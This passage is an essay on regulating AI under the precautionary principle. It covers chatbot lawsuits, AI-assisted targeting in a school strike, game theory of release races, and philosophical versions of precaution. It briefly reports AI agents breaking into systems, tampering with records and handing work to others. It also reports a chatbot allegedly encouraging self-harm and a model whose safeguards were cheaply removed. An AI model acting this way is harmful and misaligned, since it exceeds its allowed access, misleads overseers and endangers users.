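Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had had sexualised conversations with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. In another family's case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering one's parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle several of these suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI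 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

No jury therefore decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, and a suicide rarely has a single cause. Some experts told Nolan's magazine that chatbots encourage emotional bonds because they seem human, keep up long conversations and remember personal details. Users who feel attached come back, and the company benefits. This alleged mechanism doesn't require the chatbot to have a goal. The chatbot could act only through the person who read its replies, but in this case that person was a child.

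States can use AI on people too. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A UN mission later counted 157 deaths. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

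People dispute how much AI had to do with the strike on the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials who blame the people who compile target lists. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base, on land that had once belonged to the base, and the US database still showed a military site. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to that database. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search would have turned up the school.

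Other accounts give AI a larger role. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* draws on a Bloomberg report about the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, and lists heavy reliance on AI, a compressed timetable and the outdated intelligence among the causes. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, though the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

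These accounts can all be true. Old data put the school on the target list, and haste made it less likely that anyone would notice the error. When a system produces targets faster, people have more to check. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, although people had longer than that to examine the school, since many presumably worked at once and planners had probably listed the site years before.

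US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. It remains unclear whether anyone vetted the school. A binding rule could have made vetting compulsory wherever AI speeds up the choice of targets. The case for such a rule doesn't depend on an AI system having decided by itself to attack the school, and no published evidence shows that one did.

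### Why companies add autonomy too soon

An AI agent that works unsupervised saves its buyer the cost of a supervisor. A commentary on Mondaq about a paper by Britain's digital regulators mentions a study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve roughly 15 per cent more issues per hour. An agent that could handle the calls alone would presumably save more. However, many large companies now forbid their suppliers to use AI agents at all. The commentary adds that most contracts for such agents still include a promise that the system will behave as specified, and that this promise is becoming hard to keep with frontier models.

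Suppose two firms sell similar AI products, and each must decide whether to release a more autonomous version that it has not finished testing. The table shows their profits, using invented figures.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A holds back | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 9 |
| Firm A releases | A earns 9, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If one of two rival firms, A and B, releases an AI system while the other holds back, it takes most of the other's customers. If both release, they share the customers as before, and both pay for the outages and complaints that follow. If B holds back, A earns 9 by releasing and 6 by holding back. If B releases, A earns 3 by releasing and 1 by holding back. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both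 had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can lead firms to release even when their managers would prefer to wait.

A regulator can change the outcome by penalising release. The penalty has to exceed 3, the most a firm can gain by releasing (9 − 6). With a penalty of 4, a firm earns 5 by releasing alone, compared with 6 if it holds back, and −1 by releasing alongside its rival, compared with 1 if it holds back. Both firms then hold back, and neither pays the penalty. A penalty of 2.5 would be too small. A firm would hold back if it expected its rival to release, but it would still release if it expected its rival to hold back (6.5 against 6), so one of them would probably release. Firms will also discount a penalty they may escape, so if the regulator catches one release in four, the fine has to exceed 12.

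Since both firms prefer 6 to 3, they might agree to hold back. Each would gain by breaking the agreement, but firms that face each other repeatedly can punish a breach. Let *w* be the chance that another round follows, and suppose that each firm holds back until the other releases, then releases in every later round. Keeping the agreement is worth 6/(1 − *w*) on average. Breaking it is worth 9 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*), since the firm gets 9 at once and 3 in each later round. A firm does at least as well by keeping the agreement if *w* is at least one half.

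Mutual restraint between firms works only if each can see what the other is doing and neither believes that one breach could win it the market for good. Both conditions are doubtful in AI, because companies use new models internally before anyone outside knows about them, and a company with a better model may be able to use it to build the next one.

Harm to outsiders would remain a problem even if the firms kept their agreement. Suppose people outside the two firms lose 4 for each product released, and the firms could agree to a short delay followed by a joint release that earns them 7 each. Together they would make 14 instead of the 12 they make by holding back, so they would choose the joint release. Outsiders would lose 8, reducing the total for everyone from 12 to 6. The firms would have no reason to consider that loss, because they are bargaining only over their own earnings. If the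 law made each firm pay for the harm its product does, the joint release would earn each of them only 3, and they would prefer to hold back.

### How companies have behaved

At least two episodes before 2026 largely fit the two-firm example. Google refused to release a chatbot that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had developed there, so they left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Three years later, Nolan reports, Google rehired both and licensed some of their company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude and withheld it for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, holding back likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had hoped to avoid began anyway.

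Anthropic has since loosened some of its promises. In its first safety policy, in September 2023, it promised to define a fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* showed that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under third-level safeguards without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. The company replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old wording. In February 2026 it also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and critics faulted it for this in a public statement that November, as The Next Web reported.

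According to Fudan University's summary of a report that Anthropic published in June, a laboratory that stops while its competitors continue falls behind without achieving its wider safety aims. The firm in the table that earns 1 is in this position, and its rival's product still harms outsiders. Anthropic proposed instead that the leading laboratories slow down together and prove to one another that they had done so. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he did not think the call was genuine. It is hard to tell from outside, because a laboratory that promises to stop if everyone else stops doesn't have to do anything until the others stop.

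Some events of 2026 count against the example. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 28 September it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model had fallen short of the company's safety standards in internal tests. A firm in the example would have released it. The real payoffs may no longer have matched the table, since after the July break-ins an agent that misbehaved would have cost OpenAI more than it earned. But anyone who adjusts the payoffs after each exception is no longer testing the example. The delay was short in any case, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

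On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give itself time to improve its security and its work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, even though US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and a firm that delays by six weeks when its rivals don't would be expected to suffer for it.

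The share price is weak evidence that restraint pays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day and that Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins.

The delay may also have done little to reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits with the same group's model of AI progress. A 14-day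 wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on guesses about how much AI speeds up its own development, but they suggest that Anthropic gave up less than the headlines implied.

Restraint might benefit a company in other ways. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi quotes him on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and calls it "a cool dynamic", but thinks the best current practice is still woefully inadequate. In the two-firm example, a bonus above 3 for holding back would work as well as a penalty above 3 for releasing.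 Such a bonus depends on whether recruits, customers and investors can tell real restraint from announced restraint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that ad hoc decisions to slow down are not enough.

The companies came closer to acting together in September. When Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. We would expect this from the example, in which both firms do better if neither releases. But on 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement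 between competitors.

A court may decide that endorsing an idea in public is not an agreement to carry it out. Still, an agreement between rivals to hold back a product generally raises concerns under competition law, whatever their motive, and Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. A statute that bound every company would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law and would not need to make a deal with each other.

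The White House accord of 29 September calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports, but it contains no promise to slow down. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral duty changes a firm's choice in the example only if breaking it lowers the firm's payoff by more than 3. The audits might help more, since they could show each company whether the others were keeping their word, but under the accord the reports go to the company's own board.

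Even the tech firms' accord to self-police AI development says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Two months after signing it, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Does existing law already cover the harm?

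Companies and their defenders can object that AI is already regulated. Garcia and the other families could sue without a statute about chatbots, using ordinary claims such as negligence and product liability. In October 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. The Mondaq commentary explains that in Britain, an AI agent that serves shoppers could fall under four regulators at once. Consumer law sets minimum standards for the agent's quality, data protection law limits the information it may use, and the competition authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

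These cases suggest a less burdensome remedy than new legislation. Courts can impose the kind of penalty needed in the two-firm example by making firms pay for the harm they do, but this deters firms only if victims win compensation often enough. If a release does 4 of harm and the firm always pays 4, it will hold back. If victims win compensation only a quarter of the time, the firm expects to pay 1 and will release. Victims may not know what caused their injury, or may be unable to prove that the company was careless or to afford a lawsuit. Character.AI changed its service at least a year after Setzer's death, and because the settlement terms are secret, other companies cannot use them to estimate what they would have to pay for a similar death.

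General law also has gaps. British regulators warn in their paper that AI agents in simulated markets have settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to. Competition law usually targets agreements or contact between rivals, and here there may be neither, even though customers pay more. According to the commentary, the paper is inconsistent because it describes harms unlike those that existing law was made for, yet still calls that law adequate. Consumer protection law does not help the families in Minab. The laws of war applied there, and the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but those laws did not lead anyone to correct the school's entry.

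Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, by a legal scholar, describes US law on AI as a patchwork of rules for particular technologies, such as the 2025 federal act on intimate images published without consent. It proposes instead to derive duties from the interests that AI can damage, including privacy, equality and safety. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and does not want compliance with new rules to shield a company from lawsuits. That combination seems sensible, because a regulator can require a safeguard before anyone is hurt, and a court can compensate people whom the safeguard fails to protect.

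### Present harms and future agency

Other critics accept the need for regulation but think that talk of machines acting on their own helps the companies that sell them. *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* argues that calling AI systems autonomous agents treats them as newcomers to human society, when they are technologies that give some people power over others. It therefore recommends asking who gains from an AI product and who loses. It also recasts the alignment problem as one of aligning companies, rather than AI systems, with human values, and argues that the way to do this is to regulate the industry.

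The critics could add that a legislature has limited time, and that companies selling chatbots to children benefit if it spends that time on a machine revolt that may never happen. A company that warns that its technology is immensely dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of existential risks to humanity, and its share sale was the largest on record.

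In 2026, concern about AI's present harms and fear of losing control of it seem to have strengthened each other rather than competed. The writer Jasmine Sun, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, describes how popular anger about data centres and AI companies merged with this fear after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. She had been unsure this would happen, because many on the left had long distrusted AI safety researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe. One congressional bill to ban superintelligence appears to reflect both concerns. Common Dreams reports that it aims to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

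The manifesto's remedy is close to the precautionary argument's, since both call for binding duties on companies. The two-firm example doesn't assume that AI has agency, because its only agents are the firms. The critics' warning applies more strongly when legislators decide which uses of AI a law should cover. A law limited to developers of frontier models would probably not have covered Character.AI, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

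## What the precautionary principle requires

The argument's fourth premise is that uncertainty about whether AI will act on goals of its own is no reason to delay regulation. This premise alone doesn't give a reason to regulate, and versions of the precautionary principle differ mostly in how much they add to it. Some only forbid governments to use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Others require governments to act, or require the people behind a risky activity to show that it is safe.

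### Harm, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that the many wordings of the principle share a structure. Each describes a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether an activity will cause it, and a remedy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls these the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the recommended precaution, and he thinks people should specify them separately for each problem. One version he gives would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Another applies only if there is some scientific evidence of such harm, and then calls for replacing the activity with an alternative if possible. Nobody can prove that AI agents will never do irreversible harm, so the first version would ban them at once. Under the second, people would argue over what the evidence is and what could replace the agents.

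A legislature can adjust the strength of its precautions over time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises the work of the economist Alan Randall, who holds that stronger evidence or a graver threat justifies a more potent remedy. He also wants remedies that produce further evidence about the threat, and would accept weaker evidence for using them.

Three documents have shaped most of the debate. The United Nations adopted the Rio Declaration in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread Statement in 1998. The European Commission published a document in 2000 explaining how it would apply the principle in EU policy.

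| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | Commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Harm to human health or the environment | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health |
| Knowledge | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, even if some causes and effects remain unproven | Reasonable grounds for concern after a preliminary scientific evaluation |
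| Remedy | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, after a look at all alternatives, including no action | Proportionate measures, open to review as evidence comes in |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On those who propose the activity | On the producer where the law requires approval before sale, otherwise case by case |

The Wingspread and Commission texts were written with pollution, chemicals and food in mind. They could cover an AI system that might kill people, but hardly one that only breaks into a company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Anyone who cites them in favour of AI regulation is extending them by analogy.

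The Rio text only forbids governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for inaction. A government could comply and still do nothing by giving another reason, such as cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls principles of this kind trivial, because no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel replies that they still rule out some ways of deciding. A cost-benefit analysis needs probabilities, so a government that insisted on one before acting would never act against a danger whose probability nobody can estimate. A legislator can misuse the inequality near the start of this discussion in the same way, by treating an unknown *p* as zero. Opponents of AI regulation do appeal to uncertainty, so the premise matters even in its weakest form.

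Wingspread goes further, because it calls for measures and shifts the burden of proof. Critics have taken this to mean that a developer must prove safety with absolute certainty, which would stop nearly all new technology. Defenders answer that the proof only has to reach some threshold. For AI agents, the choice of threshold largely determines whether the principle would allow them. A developer could show that an agent kept within its limits in 10,000 trial runs, but a law that required proof that it always will would in effect ban AI agents, because nobody can prove that.

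The burden of proof also affects what people find out. If a product counts as safe until proven otherwise, its maker may prefer not to investigate. A duty to demonstrate safety would have given OpenAI another reason to turn on its monitoring in July, though nothing suggests that it left the monitoring off to avoid bad news. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposes sharing the burden. Those who want regulation would have to offer some evidence of serious harm, and those who want approval would have to supply information about the product.

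### How much must anyone know?

We cannot rule out dangerous AI agency, but that alone does not justify precautions, since we also cannot rule out a spreadsheet program bringing down a government. The philosopher Hopster writes that a catastrophe must be minimally plausible, not merely imagined, to justify precautions. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". David Resnik, a bioethicist, judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, analogy with known cases and explanatory power. On his account, a threat can be plausible even if we think it very unlikely.

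Dangerous AI agency covers several claims with unequal support. One is that an agent may do serious damage by forbidden means while pursuing an assigned task, and the break-ins of 2026 are precedents for this. Another is that a system may keep harmful goals from task to task and pursue them until nobody can stop it. Researchers can describe, step by step, how this would happen. There is evidence for some of the early steps, since OpenAI's agents tampered with records and handed a project on to a newcomer. There is much less evidence for the later steps, because nobody has reported an agent that its operators could not shut down. The argument doesn't depend on the claim that a machine may have full agency, which remains only a possibility.

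It therefore seems reasonable to demand a described mechanism with some evidence for its steps. This demand excludes the spreadsheet without requiring anyone to wait for the catastrophe. But a detailed story can sound more likely than it is. If a path to disaster has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole path has a chance of about 11 per cent. There may be several paths, which would make the overall chance of disaster higher.

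Some philosophers would build caution into how evidence is interpreted. Scientists usually prefer to miss a real effect than to report a false one, but a regulator who misses a real danger may do more harm than one who raises a false alarm. Toxicologists already allow for this when they take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set a limit for humans. A regulator of AI could likewise treat a model as able to do something dangerous once it comes close in tests. Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this can count the same harm two or three times. Cautious scientists inflate their estimate of the danger, then cautious officials apply a cautious rule to that estimate. It would be more honest to put the safety margin in one place, where everybody can see it.

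### The least bad worst case

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, proposed in 2006 a version of the principle for decisions without probabilities. It uses the *maximin* rule, which compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, the rule is far too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an option that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the 7 or 6, giving up a possible 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions:

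1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or any estimate is very insecure.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under discussion are realistic.

AI agency meets the condition about probabilities, and it meets the one about unacceptable outcomes if losing control of AI could kill very many people. Whether those outcomes are realistic depends on the evidence just described. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because somebody who hopes that AI will find a cure for a parent's illness cares a great deal about them. Gardiner's version therefore supports precautions that keep most of the benefits, such as a duty to report incidents, better than it supports a long halt. A defender of the halt could reply, as the economist Jonathan Aldred does about some other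 catastrophes, that some losses are so bad that no gain could outweigh them.

Applying maximin can even lead to rejecting precaution. Suppose, using invented figures, that early rules cause a loss of 5, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, and nobody knows whether the rules would work. The worst case is then a loss of 105 with the rules and 100 without them, so maximin favors having no early rules.

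| | Danger comes, rules would work | Danger comes, rules would fail | No danger comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rules | −5 | −105 | −5 |
| No early rules | −100 | −100 | 0 |

The worst outcome with early rules is −105, because the catastrophe (−100) can happen despite the rules (−5). The worst outcome without them is −100, so maximin favours doing nothing. A different criterion, *minimax regret*, compares each option with the best one available in each situation and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 5 with early rules and 95 without them, so this criterion favours early rules.

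The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found the same clash in the case of a dying lake, where a chemical might save the lake or only add to the damage. He kept to maximin and concluded that the cautious choice was to leave the lake alone. Few people who worry about AI would accept the equivalent verdict about AI. Gardiner avoids that verdict by requiring that the cautious option guarantee an acceptable minimum, but a law in one country can't guarantee this while companies elsewhere keep building AI.

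Steel objects instead that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules would give the same answer. Agreement about the easy case therefore doesn't tell us what to do when precaution requires large sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner has captured even the clear cases, and argues that the varied safety practices of navigators fit our intuitions better.

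Worst cases might also deserve extra weight even when probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends paying more attention to worse outcomes even if their probabilities are precise. If that is right, the case for precaution about AI would not depend on the lack of a reliable estimate of *p*. Worst cases need not get all the weight, so large benefits could still count.

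Nassim Taleb and his co-authors argued for a stricter version of the principle in a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops. They were concerned with ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing each time, has about a 63 per cent chance of being ruined within 1,000 bets, however large the winnings along the way. Taleb and his co-authors therefore reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harms that are irreversible and can spread through a whole system, and place the burden of proof on whoever would create the risk. They do not apply the principle to harms that stay local.

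AI agents could plausibly pose a risk of ruin, since software copies itself easily and runs on connected machines. But the damage in 2026 was local, so the argument needs evidence of how a break-in could lead to damage that nobody can repair. It also assumes that the risk doesn't shrink quickly with experience. If one generation of AI had a 1 per cent chance of causing ruin and each later generation had half the chance of the previous one, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent however long development continued. Taleb's reasoning is an argument against continuing at a constant risk, and a rule that made developers reduce the risk sharply with every generation would largely satisfy it.

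### Turning the rule on its own remedy

Sunstein's main objection is to a strong form of the principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Every option carries some such risk, so the strong form forbids every option. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates this with climate policy, where letting emissions continue may kill people and cutting them may cause economic changes that also leave many people worse off. The strong form would likewise forbid both regulating AI and leaving it unregulated.

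Randall replies that hardly anyone defends a principle that applies to every risk, however small, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Steel thinks the objection needs a fuller answer. A minimum standard of evidence won't help if the side effects of the remedy also meet it. Considering only one danger at a time won't help either. A surgeon who gives antibiotics to prevent infection is being cautious about infection, but a sensible policy on antibiotics also has to consider resistant bacteria.

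Steel's own answer has two tests. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires people to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass. Steel would find the right version by first setting a safety target and then choosing the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent results.

The least demanding version of the precautionary principle requires us to stop any activity that might possibly lead to catastrophe, meaning severe harm to many millions of people. AI agents might lead to catastrophe, so the principle requires us to stop them. But stopping them might also lead to catastrophe, since AI might have found a drug that would have ended a pandemic. The principle therefore also requires us not to stop them, and so it fails the consistency test. This is a better reason to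 reject "we cannot rule it out" than a general dislike of speculation, because anyone who uses that argument against AI agents must also accept it as an argument against stopping them.

Under a more demanding version of the principle, an activity should be restricted if someone can describe how it would lead to catastrophe and has some evidence for the steps. AI agents meet this condition, though the evidence is weaker for the later steps. A remedy may also meet it, depending on what the remedy is.

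A ten-year worldwide halt to advanced AI would probably lead to deaths from diseases that AI, which already has uses in medicine, would have helped to treat. If AI would otherwise have saved a million lives a year, an invented figure, the halt would result in ten million more deaths. If only one country halted for ten years, less careful developers abroad might also take the lead and bring about the danger the halt was meant to prevent.

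Compulsory testing that delayed the most capable agents for three months would lead to at most 250,000 deaths at the same rate. The real figure would be lower, since doctors and researchers could keep using earlier models. That is a grave harm, but less than the catastrophe in the harm condition, so the testing passes. A duty to report incidents passes easily, because it is hard to describe how a report could lead to a catastrophe.

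Only precautions that would meet the safety target should be compared for efficiency. Reporting costs less than testing, but it would not meet the target by itself because a report arrives after the event. For AI, it's possible that no precaution is both strong enough to meet the target and mild enough to pass the consistency test. The legislature could not then use the principle to choose a precaution, and would have to weigh one catastrophe against another.

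The result also depends on whether a lost benefit counts as a harm. Stephen John, a philosopher of public health, argues that a government's duty not to harm people is weightier than its duty to do them good, so benefits that regulation prevents count for less. Steel replies that passing a regulation is a government action, so the harms it causes fall under the weightier duty. The government does seem to harm a patient who dies because a law keeps an existing drug off the market. It is less clear that the government harms a patient whose drug nobody has invented yet, and most of the benefits in the AI case are like the uninvented drug.

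Manson's review questions Steel's use of the word "catastrophe". Steel writes that a carbon tax costing between 1 and 3.5 per cent of the world's output by 2050 would not be an economic catastrophe, but he offers no scale for comparing economic catastrophes with medical ones. The test above also lacks such a scale. If 250,000 deaths counted as a catastrophe, compulsory testing would fail that test too.

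### Peterson's proof

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2006) argues that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice, regardless of a precaution's side effects. His second proof uses a weak form of the principle: if two options could lead to equally terrible outcomes, we should prefer the one that is sufficiently less likely to do so, provided the danger is not negligible. Two AI policies can illustrate the conflict.

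1. Policy A has a 50 per cent chance of large benefits, a 48 per cent chance of small benefits and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe.
2. Make the large benefits less likely, at 40 per cent. The policy is now worse.
3. Peterson assumes that some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for this. Suppose that a reduction to 1 per cent does so, leaving a 59 per cent chance of small benefits. Call the result policy B.
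4. A and B are then equally good.
5. But B is clearly less likely to lead to catastrophe, so the precautionary principle ranks B above A.

B cannot be both better than A and exactly as good as A. The formal proof also assumes that people can rank all their options, and that if one option is at least as good as another whatever happens, they never prefer the other.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects the assumption in step 3. People who consider some outcomes too terrible to trade against ordinary gains will deny that any exact balance exists, and that denial is much of what they mean by precaution. He adds that the proof requires a complete list of possible outcomes. The damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer was a surprise, and many defenders of the precautionary principle think the principle matters most in such cases.

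Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves related results that do not require people to compare every pair of outcomes or likelihoods. One of these results needs only two conditions. The precautionary condition treats two options as equally acceptable if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. The other condition holds that, all else being equal, an option gets better as its worse outcomes become less likely. If two policies each carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to produce useful medicines when catastrophe is avoided, the precautionary condition allows either policy, while the other condition requires the one with the medicines. Stewart concedes that a defender of precaution might bring in other considerations when the dangers are equal, and there seems to be no reason not to.

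The proofs do succeed against anyone who gives avoiding catastrophe strict priority but is also willing to trade it off against benefits. Almost nobody would give up all of AI's benefits to reduce the chance of disaster very slightly, so most supporters of regulation are willing to trade. They should then give up strict priority and treat precaution as one weighty consideration among several, which leaves more room for dispute about each rule. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson thinks the principle can still guide what policymakers believe under uncertainty, though not which action they choose.

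### Acting without a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and expressing it as a percentage makes it look more exact than it is.

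This is a strong objection to multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss. It is weaker against a principle designed for decisions in which nobody knows the probabilities, and it applies equally to people who call the chance of disaster negligible. Giving every outcome the same probability doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the two outcomes are that AI obeys or disobeys, disobedience gets a probability of one half, but splitting disobedience into harmless and disastrous cases raises that to two thirds.

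Narayanan and Kapoor also think that when a state restricts people's freedom, it owes them reasons that those who disagree about the danger could accept. The philosopher Simon Caney's argument about climate change suggests one. He objects to gambles in which the benefits go mostly to the people taking the risk and the losses fall on others who never agreed to it. A citizen who thinks AI is probably safe can still accept that a company shouldn't be the only judge of a danger to everyone else. This reason supports inspection and reporting more clearly than a ban, which would also take AI away from people who want to use it.

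In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin make the legal case for precaution, arguing that the law should regulate both particular uses of AI and the technology itself, starting in research and development. AI systems learn tasks that nobody programmed, their makers cannot easily read their inner workings, and people can copy them at little cost. In one experiment they describe, researchers spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model then answered a question it had previously refused, about recreating the 1918 influenza virus. A law about medical or financial uses of AI would not have applied to the decision to release that model.

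The experiment is good evidence that people can misuse a model, but weak evidence that a model will act on goals of its own. Arbel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about both the harms and the benefits of AI favours precaution. But uncertainty on both sides would support a warning against regulation just as well, so the conclusion needs some difference between them. The most likely difference is that people can usually still enjoy a delayed benefit later, while nobody can reverse an extinction. For those who die during the delay, however, the loss is just as permanent. Arbel and colleagues also expect that without guardrails the benefits will never arrive or will go to a select few. If they are right, regulation would sacrifice less than its opponents think, and more of it would pass Steel's consistency test.

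### Precaution on behalf of AI systems

The principle can also be used to protect AI systems from people. McClelland (2026) explains in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* that, on one common view, a system matters morally if it is sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad to it. Companies that exploit sentient AI systems as if they weren't sentient could cause suffering on an industrial scale. Protecting systems that aren't sentient would waste resources that could have helped people or animals. Since the suffering would be much worse than the waste, philosophers such as Jonathan Birch recommend low-cost protections once the chance of sentience would be "irresponsible to ignore". Similar reasoning about animals informed Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022.

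The knowledge condition is harder to apply here than to dangerous behaviour. Researchers can watch what an agent does, but they do not agree on what would count as a sign of consciousness in a machine. McClelland doubts that anyone can say confidently which side of a threshold a given system falls on. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed not building AI that might be conscious, but that requires distinguishing systems that might be conscious from those that certainly aren't, and people disagree about that too.

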